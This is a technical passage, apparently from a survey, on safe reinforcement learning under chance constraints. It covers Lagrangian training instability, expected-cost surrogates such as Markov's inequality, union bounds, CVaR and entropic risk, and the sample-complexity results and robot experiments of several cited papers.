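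With δ = 0.1, the memoryless policy that maximizes the Lagrangian switches from always risky to always safe at λ = 10. If the policy maximized the Lagrangian exactly in each round, an always-risky round would raise λ by 0.9η and an always-safe round would lower it by 0.1η. Training would settle into a cycle of about one risky round for every nine safe ones, and no round would produce a good policy.

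Gradient ascent does worse. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to p, the probability of playing risky at each step, is

10 − 10λ(1 − p)^9.

The constrained optimum, p ≈ 0.0105 with λ ≈ 1.10, is the unstable point found earlier. At p = 1 the derivative is 10 for every λ. An agent that nearly always plays risky violates the limit in nearly every episode, so playing risky slightly less often gives up reward and prevents almost no violations. Even at p = 0.5, a common starting point, reducing p raises the Lagrangian only if λ exceeds 512, and at p = 0.9 only if λ exceeds a billion.

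A learner that starts on the safe side eventually has the same problem. While it commits no violations, λ falls. Once λ drops below 1, playing risky is advantageous even at p = 0, and a policy that adjusts faster than the multiplier reaches p = 1 before λ can rise enough to prevent it. λ then grows without limit while the policy stays at p = 1.

This conflicts with the convergence theorem because the example has no local saddle point. Only the two extreme policies, always playing risky and always playing safe, can be local maxima of the Lagrangian. Always playing risky is infeasible. Always playing safe leaves slack in the constraint, so its multiplier would have to be zero, but at λ = 0 the agent prefers to play risky. Chow and colleagues state that strict feasibility guarantees a local saddle point, but always playing safe is strictly feasible here and no local saddle point exists. Their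 proof also assumes that the policy reached at each λ changes smoothly with λ, but here it jumps.

### Adding a quadratic penalty

An augmented Lagrangian can make the constrained optimum stable. Let g(p) = 0.9 − (1 − p)^10 be the excess violation probability, and subtract (β/2) · g(p)² from the Lagrangian. At the constrained optimum g is zero, so the new term changes neither the value nor the slope there. It does change the curvature, which becomes

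90λ(1 − p)^8 − 100β(1 − p)^18.

Since (1 − p)^10 = 0.9 at that point, the curvature is negative exactly when β > λ ≈ 1.10. For any such β, the optimum is a local maximum, and gradient ascent that starts close enough will stay near it.

"Close enough" can be a strict requirement. With λ at 1.10, the always-risky policy has the higher value until β reaches about 22. Even at β = 22, gradient ascent reaches the constrained optimum only from starting points below p ≈ 0.28, and from p = 0.5 it ends at the always-risky policy. It is therefore important to start from a cautious policy, and a larger coefficient only partly makes up for starting from a risky one.

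The quadratic term also does not remove the cause of the duality gap. The memoryless optimum that it stabilizes earns 0.105, while mixed and history-dependent policies can earn 1.0. If the agent decides at the first step to play risky throughout with probability q, and safe throughout otherwise, the Lagrangian is 10q − λ(q − 0.1). At λ = 10 this is flat in q, and any positive β makes q = 0.1 the unique maximum, so a policy that can remember its first choice earns the full 1.0 under the penalty.

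The extra term is harder to estimate from samples because it is not an average over episodes. Its gradient is β times g times the gradient of g, and estimating g and its gradient from the same batch biases the product. Lu and Yi use such a penalty in their training method and draw independent samples for g and its gradient.

Montenegro and colleagues derive a quadratic penalty differently. They subtract (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian to discourage large multipliers, so the best multiplier for a given policy is the policy's excess divided by ω. Substituting this back eliminates the multiplier and leaves a penalty of 1/(2ω) times the squared excess. In the ten-step example with a remembered first choice, the solution is q = 0.1 + 10ω, so keeping the violation probability below 0.11 requires ω < 0.001.

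### Mixing saved policies

When training cycles between always risky and always safe, the designer can get a good solution by saving the policies along the way. Before each episode, the system draws one saved policy at random and follows it to the end. With one risky policy for every nine safe ones, this reproduces the mixed policy that attains the dual value.

This works beyond the example. Let v_k be the violation probability of the policy in round k, and suppose that λ starts at zero and moves by η(v_k − δ), without sampling error. The multiplier after K rounds is at least η times the total excess, so

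average of v_k ≤ δ + λ_K/(ηK).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the mixture's violation probability approaches the limit or falls below it. If each policy also maximizes the Lagrangian at its own λ, squaring the update and summing over the rounds shows that the mixture earns at least D* − η/2. The mixture can therefore approach the dual value even when no single policy in the class does. These guarantees don't apply to a learner stuck at the always-risky policy, because its multiplier keeps growing by 0.9η per round.

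Averaging the *parameters* of the saved policies produces a policy that behaves very differently from the mixture, and the result depends on how the policy is parameterized. If the parameter is p itself, the average in the example is p = 0.1, which violates the limit in 65.1% of episodes. Neural networks usually output a logit, a number x that becomes the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the risky and safe policies have logits of 10 and −10, the average logit in the example is −8, so the averaged policy plays risky about once in 3,000 steps and earns about 0.003.

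A designer can also train the mixture directly. In the parameter-based exploration that Montenegro and colleagues study, the learner adjusts a probability distribution over policy parameters and draws one set of parameters for each episode. This is a mixed policy as long as the deployed system keeps drawing new parameters for each episode. Deploying only the centre of the learned distribution loses the benefit of mixing.

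### Rare violations and smoothed indicators

When the violation probability is near δ, a learner sees about one violation in every 1/δ episodes, so estimates from much smaller batches are right on average but very noisy. With δ = 0.001 and batches of 100 episodes, about 90% of batches contain no violation. In those batches the fine contributes nothing to the policy gradient, and λ falls by 0.001η. A batch with one violation raises λ by 0.009η.

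The standard error of v̂ with N episodes, relative to δ, is √((1 − δ)/(δN)). Measuring a violation probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 episodes, and for 0.01% it takes about a million. A learner that needs thousands of updates cannot run that many episodes for each one. Importance sampling, which Chow and colleagues suggest as future work, makes violations more common in the simulator, for example by giving the drone stronger gusts, and weights each episode by the ratio of its probability under normal conditions to its probability in the modified simulator. This helps only if the designer already knows roughly what causes the failures.

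Some designers replace the indicator with a smooth curve so that they can differentiate the cost through a simulator. A common choice is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−(C − b)/h)), where h sets the width of the transition. This introduces bias. In the ten-step example with h = 0.1, an episode with exactly one risky step has a cost equal to the budget and counts as half a violation. A memoryless policy can then raise p to about 0.020 and appear to meet the 10% limit when 18.4% of its episodes are violations. With h = 0.5, the curve instead overstates the violation rate, giving 11.9% even for a policy that is always safe. A smaller h reduces the bias for costs away from the budget but makes the gradient vanish for nearly every episode. Moving the centre of the curve to 0.5 would fix this example, where costs are whole numbers.

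### Bounding every policy's violation probability at once

If there are finitely many states and actions, the learner can estimate the transition probabilities and then plan. Yi, Lu and Wu do this in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* by simulating every deterministic policy in the estimated model, discarding those that violate the limit too often, and choosing the best of the rest. With two actions and 100 states, there are 2^100 deterministic policies. The number of samples required grows as the square of the number of states, and rises sharply if any policy's violation probability is very close to δ.

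Lu and Yi avoid testing policies one at a time by writing the violation probability as a recursion. They first restrict the budget to finitely many values. To do this, they cut off the discounted cost after H steps, choosing H so that the remaining cost is at most a small allowance, and subtract that allowance from the budget. They then measure cost in small units, rounding the budget down and each step's cost up. Any policy that passes the rounded test therefore satisfies the original constraint.

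Let q_t(s, u) be the probability of overspending when the agent is in state s at step t with u units left, and let w_t(s, a) be the rounded cost of action a. Then

q_t(s, u) = Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) · q_{t+1}(s', u − w_t(s, a)),

where a is the action that the policy takes there. At step H, q is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Computing backwards from H gives the policy's violation probability at the start.

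The learner does not know p, so it draws n next states for each state-action pair and forms a set of transition probabilities consistent with the sample. At every step of the recursion it uses the member of the set that makes overspending most likely. Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. If all the sets contain the true probabilities, the certificate is an upper bound on the violation probability of *every* policy in the class, including one the planner picked because it looked good on this data. An ordinary estimate would be unreliable for a policy picked this way, since searching many policies tends to turn up one whose estimated risk is too low.

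The same sets apply at every time step and budget level, so a finer budget grid takes more computation but no more data. Lu and Yi also avoid adding an error margin at each step. They measure the gap between the estimated and true models by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up along a trajectory. If the divergence is at most κ for each state-action pair, it is at most Hκ for an episode of H steps, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in any violation probability by √(Hκ/2).

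### How many samples are enough

Lu and Yi prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the method succeeds with

|S||A| · (1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²))

samples in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The returned policy satisfies the original chance constraint with high probability. Its reward is within ε, plus any error of the planner, of the best policy in the class that passes the rounded test with a margin of ρ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 1,000 and the second by 10. The theorem assumes that each action can lead to only a few next states.

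They also prove a lower bound that matches, up to logarithmic factors, for learners that return deterministic policies. In the hard cases, each state has one good action, which differs from the others only in a slightly lower chance of leaving the state. Each sample reveals so little about this difference that no learner can find enough of the good actions with fewer samples than the bound.

The two bounds leave open whether a more efficient method exists when δ is small. The margin ρ cannot exceed δ, so δ = 0.001 makes 1/ρ² at least a million. The lower bound does not rule out a more efficient method, because the hard cases for its safety term allow violations in more than a fifth of episodes.

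The comparison with policies that pass the *rounded* test also matters, because a policy whose cost often lands just under the budget may satisfy the constraint but fail the test. Lu and Yi tested the method on a battery in a small power network, with a budget of 0.30, 48 steps and a rounding unit of 0.0015. In the worst case, rounding and the tail allowance together use 0.077 of that budget, about a quarter.

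The bounds apply to the number of samples, not to computing time. Lu and Yi assume a planner that does the computation, and they prove that exact planning over deterministic policies is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic. In their experiments, they enumerated a short list of candidate policies.

The battery problem has 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies, and the discounted overload on the power lines may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 0.15. With up to 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the method returned no policy. With 1,500 it returned one in 59 of 60 trials, and with more samples it returned one in every trial. Up to 3,500 samples, it returned a cautious policy with a reward of 4.452. With 5,000 samples per pair, or 4.4 million in all, it returned the best feasible candidate in every trial, but that policy's reward of 4.464 was only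 about 0.3% higher. All 599 returned policies met the limit.

In a synthetic problem with 256 policies and a limit of 0.13, the method needed more than 2,000 samples per pair to return a policy reliably. With eight million samples per pair, it averaged 4.400, compared with a best possible 4.404, and every policy it returned was again feasible.

For the battery, the theorem's proof requires an accuracy that corresponds to about ten billion samples per pair, but 5,000 were enough in practice. Using fewer samples does not compromise safety, because an accepted certificate is valid at any sample size as long as the sets contain the true probabilities. Too few samples only make the method more likely to return nothing.

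### Learning without a model

Lu and Yi's second algorithm trains a stochastic policy from episodes, without estimating the transitions. The policy can depend on the time and the rounded remaining budget. The algorithm uses the gradient of the indicator described above, with a fixed quadratic penalty instead of an adjusting multiplier. During training, it uses a limit of δ − 2ρ instead of δ. To reduce noise, it updates its previous gradient estimate at each step and recalculates it periodically from a large batch.

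The guarantee concerns stationarity, meaning the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The gradient of the Lagrangian must be zero, the policy must be feasible, and the multiplier can be positive only if the limit binds. With a number of samples that grows as 1/ε³, the expected residual in these conditions is at most ε. A poor policy can come close to satisfying them. In the ten-step example, a memoryless policy with a logit of −10 has almost no violations, so its multiplier can be zero, and the reward's gradient with respect to the logit is only about 0.0005. This policy nearly meets all the conditions but earns only about 0.0005.

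The proof also relies on an assumption that is hard to reconcile with a binding safety limit. It keeps the penalty coefficient β fixed and assumes that the residual shrinks in proportion to the gradient of the penalized objective. But with a fixed quadratic penalty, the implied multiplier is β times the excess violation, so if the excess goes to zero, the multiplier does too, and the reward's gradient must then vanish. When greater safety would reduce reward at the optimum, training with a fixed penalty instead settles slightly above the training limit.

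Lu and Yi trained one parameter for each of the eight decision states in their synthetic problem, with β = 80, over 250,000 updates and 168 million episodes. The final policy's violation probability was 0.1277, which overshot the training limit of 0.123 but stayed below the real limit of 0.13. Its reward rose from 4.167 to 4.362, below the best deterministic policy's 4.404 and the 4.510 that a numerical search found among stochastic policies.

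The theorem covers a policy drawn at random from the training run, not the last one. Lu and Yi make this draw once and deploy the single policy it selects. They drew the policy from update 59,611, which had a reward of 4.295 and a violation probability of 0.1260 and passed a test on 602,267 fresh episodes. Drawing again before every episode would produce a mixed policy, which would need its own test.

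## Replacing the probability with an expected-cost limit

Training directly on violations is slow when they are rare. Average cost is easier to work with, because every episode provides information about it and an ordinary linear program or multiplier method can limit it. Many designers therefore replace the chance constraint with a conservative surrogate constraint, which is a limit on average cost set low enough that any policy meeting it also meets the chance constraint.

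### Markov's inequality

Suppose the cumulative cost C is never negative. Then in every episode

b · 1{C ≥ b} ≤ C,

because the left side is b if the cost reaches the budget and zero otherwise. Taking expectations and dividing by b gives Markov's inequality,

P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[C]/b.

Any policy with E[C] ≤ δb therefore satisfies the chance constraint. The planner can solve the earlier linear program with d = δb, without a budget counter. For the problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, this program has 10,000 variables instead of a million, and at least one of its optimal policies is memoryless.

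Strong duality also returns, but only for the stricter surrogate problem. In the ten-step example with b = 1 and δ = 0.1, the surrogate requires E[C] ≤ 0.1. Reward equals cost in this example, so the best reward and the dual value are both 0.1. Under the original chance constraint, a policy whose later actions depend on its first choice achieves a reward of 1.0. The surrogate's dual value is therefore not an upper bound on the reward achievable under the chance constraint.

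In this example, the surrogate loses little reward compared with the best memoryless policy, which earns 0.105, but it loses nine-tenths of the reward that policies with memory can earn.

### Harmless spending and overshoot

The loss has two sources, which we can separate exactly:

E[C] − b · P(C ≥ b) = E[C · 1{C < b}] + E[(C − b) · 1{C ≥ b}].

The first term on the right is the cost accumulated in episodes that stay below the budget. This cost does not affect the chance constraint, but the surrogate includes all of it. The second term is overshoot, the cost beyond b in episodes that violate the limit. Markov's inequality is exact only when both terms are zero, which means every episode costs either nothing or exactly b.

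With b = 1 and whole-number costs, an episode below the budget has zero cost, so the whole loss in the ten-step example comes from overshoot. With b = 3, costs in episodes that stay below the budget also contribute. The best policy under the chance constraint then takes the risky action twice in every episode and continues to the end in a tenth of them, for an expected reward of 2.8. Its expected cost is also 2.8, of which 1.8 comes from episodes that stay below the budget, 0.7 is overshoot and 0.3 is b · P(C ≥ b). The surrogate limits the total expected cost to 0.3, so the best expected reward it allows is 0.3.

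The remedy depends on which of the two sources causes most of the loss. If it is overshoot, the designer can end the episode when the budget runs out, or stop counting cost at that point. If it is harmless spending, neither change helps, and the planner must track the cost accumulated in each episode.

### Rejecting policies that never fail

Suppose every episode costs exactly 5, the budget is 10 and δ = 0.05. No episode reaches the budget, but the surrogate requires E[C] ≤ 0.5, so a solver reports that the problem is infeasible. Similarly, for the drone with a 100-unit battery, the surrogate at δ = 0.05 allows an average consumption of only 5 units, which rules out any flight that always needs 60.

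If every episode costs at least some known amount m, with m < b, the designer can apply Markov's inequality to the remainder, C − m. The limit becomes

E[C] ≤ m + δ(b − m).

With m = 5 in the first example, the corrected limit is 5.25, and the policy satisfies it. The correction does not help when some episodes have low cost. If the cost is 0 or 5 with equal probability, m is zero and the average of 2.5 again exceeds the limit of 0.5, although no episode comes near the budget.

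The same formula also works when costs can be negative, where the simple version is unsafe. If an episode's cost is 20 or −20 with equal probability, the average cost is zero, but the cost reaches a budget of 10 half the time. Setting m = −20 gives an expected-cost limit of −18.5, which correctly excludes this case.

### Leaving out the factor δ

A common mistake is to require E[C] ≤ b, which uses the right budget but drops the violation probability. Markov's inequality then guarantees only that P(C ≥ b) ≤ 1. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that an expected-cost limit can allow violations in every trajectory if their total amount is small enough. Counting only costs strictly above the budget as violations barely helps. With b = 10, a policy that costs 10.1 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the rest meets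 the limit, with an expected cost of 9.999.

The ten-step example shows how little the average determines. Each row below is a way of spending the same expected cost, and therefore of earning the same expected reward:

| How the policy takes risks | Violations when E[C] = 0.1 | Violations when E[C] = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps, in a few episodes | 1% | 10% |
| Every step with equal probability | 9.6% | 65.1% |
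| At most one step per episode | 10% | 100% |

All three policies are safe under the correct limit of δb = 0.1. If the limit is mistakenly set to b = 1, only the first stays within 10%, and a solver could return any of the three because they are all optimal for that problem.

Some designers tune the limit d by training at several values, measuring the violation rate each time, and keeping the largest d that passes. This can recover much of the reward that the surrogate loses, but above δb the inequality no longer guarantees that the policy satisfies the chance constraint. The evidence for safety is then the measured violation rate of one policy, and retraining at the same d could produce a policy from a different row of the table.

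### Adding up the risk of each step

When the requirement is to stay inside a safe set, designers usually reach for the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If U_t is 1 when step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, then

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σ_t P(U_t = 1).

The proof again uses Markov's inequality. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. A violation means N ≥ 1, so its probability is at most E[N], which is the sum on the right. This sum is linear in the occupancy measure, so requiring it to be at most δ gives an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 per unsafe step.

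Since the budget is one unsafe step, there is no harmless spending, and all the slack is overshoot. Its size follows from

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The union bound therefore overstates the violation probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode. When violations are independent and rare, this factor is close to 1. For example, if the probabilities for the individual steps sum to 0.1, the true probability of a violation is at least 0.095, however many steps there are.

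The bound becomes loose when unsafe steps come in clusters. Schmid and colleagues note that it is known to be conservative, especially over long horizons. Clustering is one reason, since a longer episode gives a failure more time to continue. A finer time step also loosens the bound, because the same failure covers more steps. Suppose a drone that makes 100 decisions per second strays too close to an obstacle for half a second. That one mistake counts as 50 unsafe steps. A limit of 0.05 on the sum permits such a mistake in only 0.1% of episodes, while the chance constraint would permit it in 5%.

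Counting only the first unsafe step removes the slack, because N can then be at most 1. The designer can end the episode at that step or, as in the exact method of Schmid and colleagues, add a flag to the state that records a violation. In a safe-set problem, the union bound lets the planner omit only this one binary variable. A cumulative budget requires a counter with many levels, so avoiding it shrinks the state space far more.

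### Dividing the risk between steps

Engineers who plan trajectories often use risk allocation, which splits the allowed probability δ into shares δ_1, δ_2, … that sum to at most δ and requires each step to be unsafe with probability at most its own share. A *Tech Briefs* account of work by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory contrasts this technique with putting an arbitrary penalty on failure states, which does not explicitly bound the probability that a mission fails.

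Equal shares can reduce the total reward. In a variant of the ten-step example, a risky action earns 3 in each of the first five steps and 1 in each of the last five. With δ = 0.1, equal shares allow a risk of 0.01 at each step, for a total reward of 0.2. Giving the whole allowance to the first five steps earns 0.3. Under an expected-cost constraint on the sum, the linear program automatically assigns risk to the steps where it earns most.

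*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to dynamic programming. Earlier methods for constrained dynamic programming required the constraint to be an expected sum of one-step costs, so they could not handle a joint chance constraint directly. The union bound provides a replacement constraint in the required form. The algorithm adds a penalty λ for every unsafe step, solves the resulting problem by ordinary dynamic programming, and uses root-finding to search for the right λ. This search resembles the bisection described earlier, but that method applies the penalty only once per failed trajectory, however long the failure lasts.

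*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still replaces a joint constraint with individual ones in this way, because a planner can write each individual constraint as an explicit formula. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses risk allocation as a baseline for drone and driving problems, with a separate share of the risk for every constraint at every step. Once the obstacles are approximated linearly, each share becomes a condition on a quantile of the normal distribution. According to the paper, the baseline is cautious because it ignores correlations. If a single gust pushes a drone towards two neighbouring obstacles, for example, the sum counts the probability of that gust twice.

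### How much reward the surrogate can lose

Chen and colleagues bound the loss for problems with a safe set, not a cumulative budget. An episode has T + 1 steps, and the agent must stay in the safe set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. Their surrogate limits the average fraction of unsafe steps to δ/(T + 1), which is the union bound divided by the number of steps. Let P* be the best reward under the chance constraint, P̂ the best reward under the surrogate, and λ̂ the surrogate's optimal multiplier. Then

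P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ · δ · T/(T + 1).

The left inequality holds because every policy that satisfies the surrogate satisfies the chance constraint. To prove the right inequality, Chen and colleagues loosen the surrogate's limit from δ/(T + 1) to δ. Every policy that satisfies the chance constraint also satisfies this looser limit, because if at most a fraction δ of episodes contain any unsafe step, the average fraction of unsafe steps is also at most δ. Loosening the limit raises the best reward by at most λ̂ times the change in the limit, because the perturbation function of an expected-cost problem is concave. When the number of steps is fixed, the concavity argument requires policies that can depend on time.

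In the ten-step example, T = 9. Raising the permitted fraction of risky steps from 0 to 1 increases the reward from 0 to 10, so λ̂ = 10. The upper bound is 0.1 + 10 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 1.0, which equals the reward of the best policy with memory.

A corollary bounds the duality gap of the original chance-constrained problem by the same quantity, λ̂ · δ · T/(T + 1). In the example, this bound is 0.9 and the gap for memoryless policies was 0.895, which is close to the worst case. The bound can be large, and it grows if safety requires a larger sacrifice in the objective. Chen and colleagues observe that the two problems coincide at δ = 0, but caution that λ̂ depends on δ, so a small δ does not guarantee a small bound.

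The same reasoning gives a bound for a cumulative budget. Suppose no episode can cost more than C_max, which is at least b. A policy that satisfies the chance constraint spends less than b in most episodes and at most C_max in a fraction δ of them, so

E[C] ≤ (1 − δ)b + δC_max.

Solving the linear program with this looser limit gives an upper bound on the true optimum, and solving it with E[C] ≤ δb gives a lower bound. Neither program needs a counter. If the two bounds are close, tracking the budget would gain little. In the ten-step example with b = 3, we can replace b with 2 in the looser limit because costs are whole numbers. The lower bound is then 0.3 and the upper bound is 2.8, which is also the true optimum.

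Unlike in the safe-set result, the looser limit approaches b as δ goes to zero, while the surrogate's limit approaches zero. At δ = 0 with b = 3, the chance constraint lets the agent play risky twice in every episode, but the surrogate forbids any cost. The surrogate is therefore least suitable for a cumulative budget with a very small allowed violation probability, unless nearly all policies incur either no cost or more than the budget.

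### Discounted counts and coin-flipping policies

Standard reinforcement learning software often discounts costs, which undermines the union bound because late violations count for less. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies a discounted surrogate for another safe-set problem. Whenever the agent is in a safe state, it must remain safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The surrogate limits the discounted number of unsafe steps over an infinite horizon to δ.

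They prove that this is conservative if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and T is small enough, because the infinite sum includes violations after step T, which make up for the discounting of earlier ones. The theorem gives no values for γ or T, and Shen and colleagues only recommend a γ close to 1. The proof also assumes that some risk remains after step T. If a policy takes all its risks in the first few steps, the discounted count is too low for every γ below 1. Tightening the limit to δγ^T avoids both problems, because every violation within T steps has a weight of at least γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the limit falls to about 37% of δ.

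*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same surrogate to sepsis treatment. Its safe set consists of the patient states and treatments that the hospital data cover well, because a learned model is unreliable elsewhere. The learned policy lowered mortality, as estimated from historical records, by 78% compared with clinicians' decisions. This estimate does not show whether the surrogate kept the probability of leaving the safe set within its limit.

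The 2024 paper is named after its flipping policies, which choose between two actions in each state by tossing a weighted coin. Shen and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy has this form. In their first experiment, a point moves from (0, 0) to (15, 15) past dangerous regions while disturbances alter its actions. At a violation probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy always went around the regions and had a mean reward of 0.867. The flipping policy sometimes cut through the middle and otherwise took a more cautious detour, with a mean reward of 1.826. The advantage disappeared at about 22%, where the limit was loose enough for a deterministic policy to cut through every time.

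For larger problems, they train ordinary policies at several cost limits, then use a small linear program to choose two of them and the probability of using each. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, this raised the reward of two standard algorithms at the same expected cost, but only where the curve of reward against cost dipped below a straight line between two of its points. These experiments do not certify a violation probability, because the union bound is informative only if the expected number of unsafe steps is below 1, and the cost limits ranged from roughly 60 to 180.

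The printed procedure for running the combined policy also tosses the coin at every step. The linear program averages the two policies' rewards and violation probabilities, which is valid if the system tosses the coin once per episode. In the ten-step example, tossing it at every step raised the violation probability from 10% to 65.1%.

### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. Each robot again had to stay in a safe set throughout an episode, with an allowed violation probability of 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone. For walking, the safe set included a base height of at least 0.67 metres and limits on tilt. The drone had to keep 0.1 metres away from obstacles and the edge of its arena.

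Their theory allows training on the violation indicator, but in practice this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was sparse. They trained on the union bound instead. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the total cost, and each safe step subtracts up to δ/(T + 1), depending on its distance from the boundary. The expected total must not exceed zero. A ten-second humanoid episode has 500 steps, so a safe step subtracts at most 0.0002, and offsetting one unsafe step takes about ten full episodes with no unsafe steps.

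The algorithm has no penalty weight or multiplier to tune. At each update, it computes the step that a standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), would take to improve the reward. If that step satisfies the estimated constraint, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it searches for the closest permitted direction.

In the walking task, the method had far fewer violations than plain PPO and a comparable final reward. In the squatting task, where the robot's base had to stay above 0.4 metres, it was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO and performed about as well. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did equally well with a suitable weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks. The trained policies ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

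Mestres and colleagues trained with a discount factor γ of 0.99 because it worked better than no discounting. They show that the violation probability is then at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the steps of the episode. Without discounting, κ = 1 and the original limit holds. For the humanoid, κ is about 30 and the bound is about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps per episode, κ is about 2,300 and the bound is about 115. Neither bound guarantees anything, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing the constant δ/(T + 1) by κ would restore the guarantee, but it would make the drone's constraint about 2,300 times stricter.

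The training procedure probably weighted late violations more heavily than this calculation suggests. It averaged discounted costs over segments of 24 or 32 steps taken from all parts of an episode, so a violation in the last second still carried some weight. The formal guarantee does not cover that estimate, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also used fewer episodes per update and larger step sizes than their theorems call for. They report violation rates as training curves over five random seeds, which show large improvements over plain PPO. Confirming that a finished controller meets the 10% and 5% limits would require counting its failures over fresh episodes.

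## Using Chernoff bounds and conditional value-at-risk

Markov's inequality weights every unit of cost equally, whether the episode ends far below the budget b or far above it. A tighter surrogate gives little weight to low-cost episodes and more to those whose cost comes close to b. The two standard choices are the Chernoff bound and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction δ of episodes. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) derives both from a single idea.

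### Replacing the indicator with a larger function

If a function of C is never negative and is at least 1 whenever C ≥ b, its expected value is at least P(C ≥ b), so a policy that keeps this expected value at or below δ satisfies the chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro use functions of the form ψ((C − b)/t), where t > 0 sets the scale and ψ is convex, nonnegative and nondecreasing, with ψ(0) = 1.

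Choosing ψ(z) = e^z gives the Chernoff constraint,

e^(−ηb) · E[e^(ηC)] ≤ δ,

where η = 1/t now measures how steeply the exponential rises and is no longer a step size.

Choosing ψ(z) = max(0, 1 + z) gives a hinge. This function is zero up to a hinge point h below the budget, then rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at b. The constraint is E[max(0, C − h)]/(b − h) ≤ δ, or, after rearranging,

h + E[max(0, C − h)]/δ ≤ b.

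For each policy, we can choose the hinge point h that minimizes the left side, and the minimum is the policy's CVaR. The minimum occurs when h is the cost that the worst fraction δ of episodes reach or exceed. The second term is then the average amount by which those episodes exceed h, so adding h gives their average cost. If costs are nonnegative, setting h = 0 gives Markov's inequality, so the CVaR constraint is never stricter than the constraint from Markov's inequality.

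The condition CVaR ≤ b is sufficient for the chance constraint if only costs strictly above b count as violations, but not if a cost of exactly b also counts. In the second case, suppose b = 1 and the agent in the ten-step example plays risky exactly once in every episode. Its CVaR is exactly b, yet every episode is a violation. The minimum is at h = b, where the division by b − h is not allowed. The hinge point h therefore has to stay below b, and with whole-number costs it is enough to consider h ≤ b − 1.

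No other function in this family gives a tighter bound than the hinge. A convex ψ with slope a at zero is never below the line 1 + az or below zero, so it is never below max(0, 1 + az), which is a rescaled hinge. For the exponential, this hinge is at h = b − 1/η. Any policy that satisfies a Chernoff constraint therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) cites the related result that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the cost distribution, CVaR is the smallest that never falls below value-at-risk (VaR), the cost threshold that only a fraction δ of episodes exceed.

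The hinge removes one of the two sources of loss in Markov's inequality, because it ignores spending below h but still counts overshoot beyond the budget. In the ten-step example with b = 3 and δ = 0.1, the best reward was 2.8 under the chance constraint and 0.3 under Markov's inequality. With a hinge at h = 2, the agent can take the risky action twice in every episode and at most 0.1 more times on average, for a reward of 2.1. With b = 1 there is no harmless spending to ignore, and the CVaR constraint gives the same reward as Markov's inequality, 0.1.

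### The Chernoff constraint as a limit on entropic risk

Taking logarithms and dividing by η turns the Chernoff constraint into

(1/η) · log E[e^(ηC)] ≤ b − (1/η) · log(1/δ).

The left side is the entropic risk of C. For small η it is close to E[C] + (η/2) · Var(C), and as η grows it approaches the highest possible cost. The right side is the budget minus about 3/η when δ = 0.05. A small η therefore penalizes variation only slightly but reduces the budget a lot, and a large η does the opposite.

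A policy has to satisfy the constraint at only one value of η. Choosing the best value for each policy turns the constraint into a limit on entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which for costs is never below CVaR. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, notes that η is hard for users to interpret and does not correspond to the risk levels of VaR and CVaR, whereas the level in EVaR has the same meaning as theirs.

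Entropic risk is popular because dynamic programming can minimize it without a budget counter. Let W_t(s) be the lowest achievable expectation of e^(η · remaining cost) from state s at step t. For an undiscounted problem with N steps, W_N = 1 and

W_t(s) = min_a e^(ηc(s, a)) · Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) · W_{t+1}(s').

This Bellman equation is multiplicative because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The cost accumulated so far multiplies the value of every action by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic and depends only on the state and the time. According to *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024), entropic risk is the only risk measure that depends only on the distribution and decomposes stage by stage in this way.

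The planner still has to choose η. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, minimize the probability that total reward is at or below a threshold. Searching a grid of η values wastes computation, because neighbouring values usually lead to the same policy. They prove that the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of η, and their algorithm finds all the resulting policies. If the rewards and transitions are drawn at random, each change almost surely affects one action in one state at one time step. A designer can then calculate each policy's true violation probability and keep the safest, which may not be the policy with the lowest Chernoff bound.

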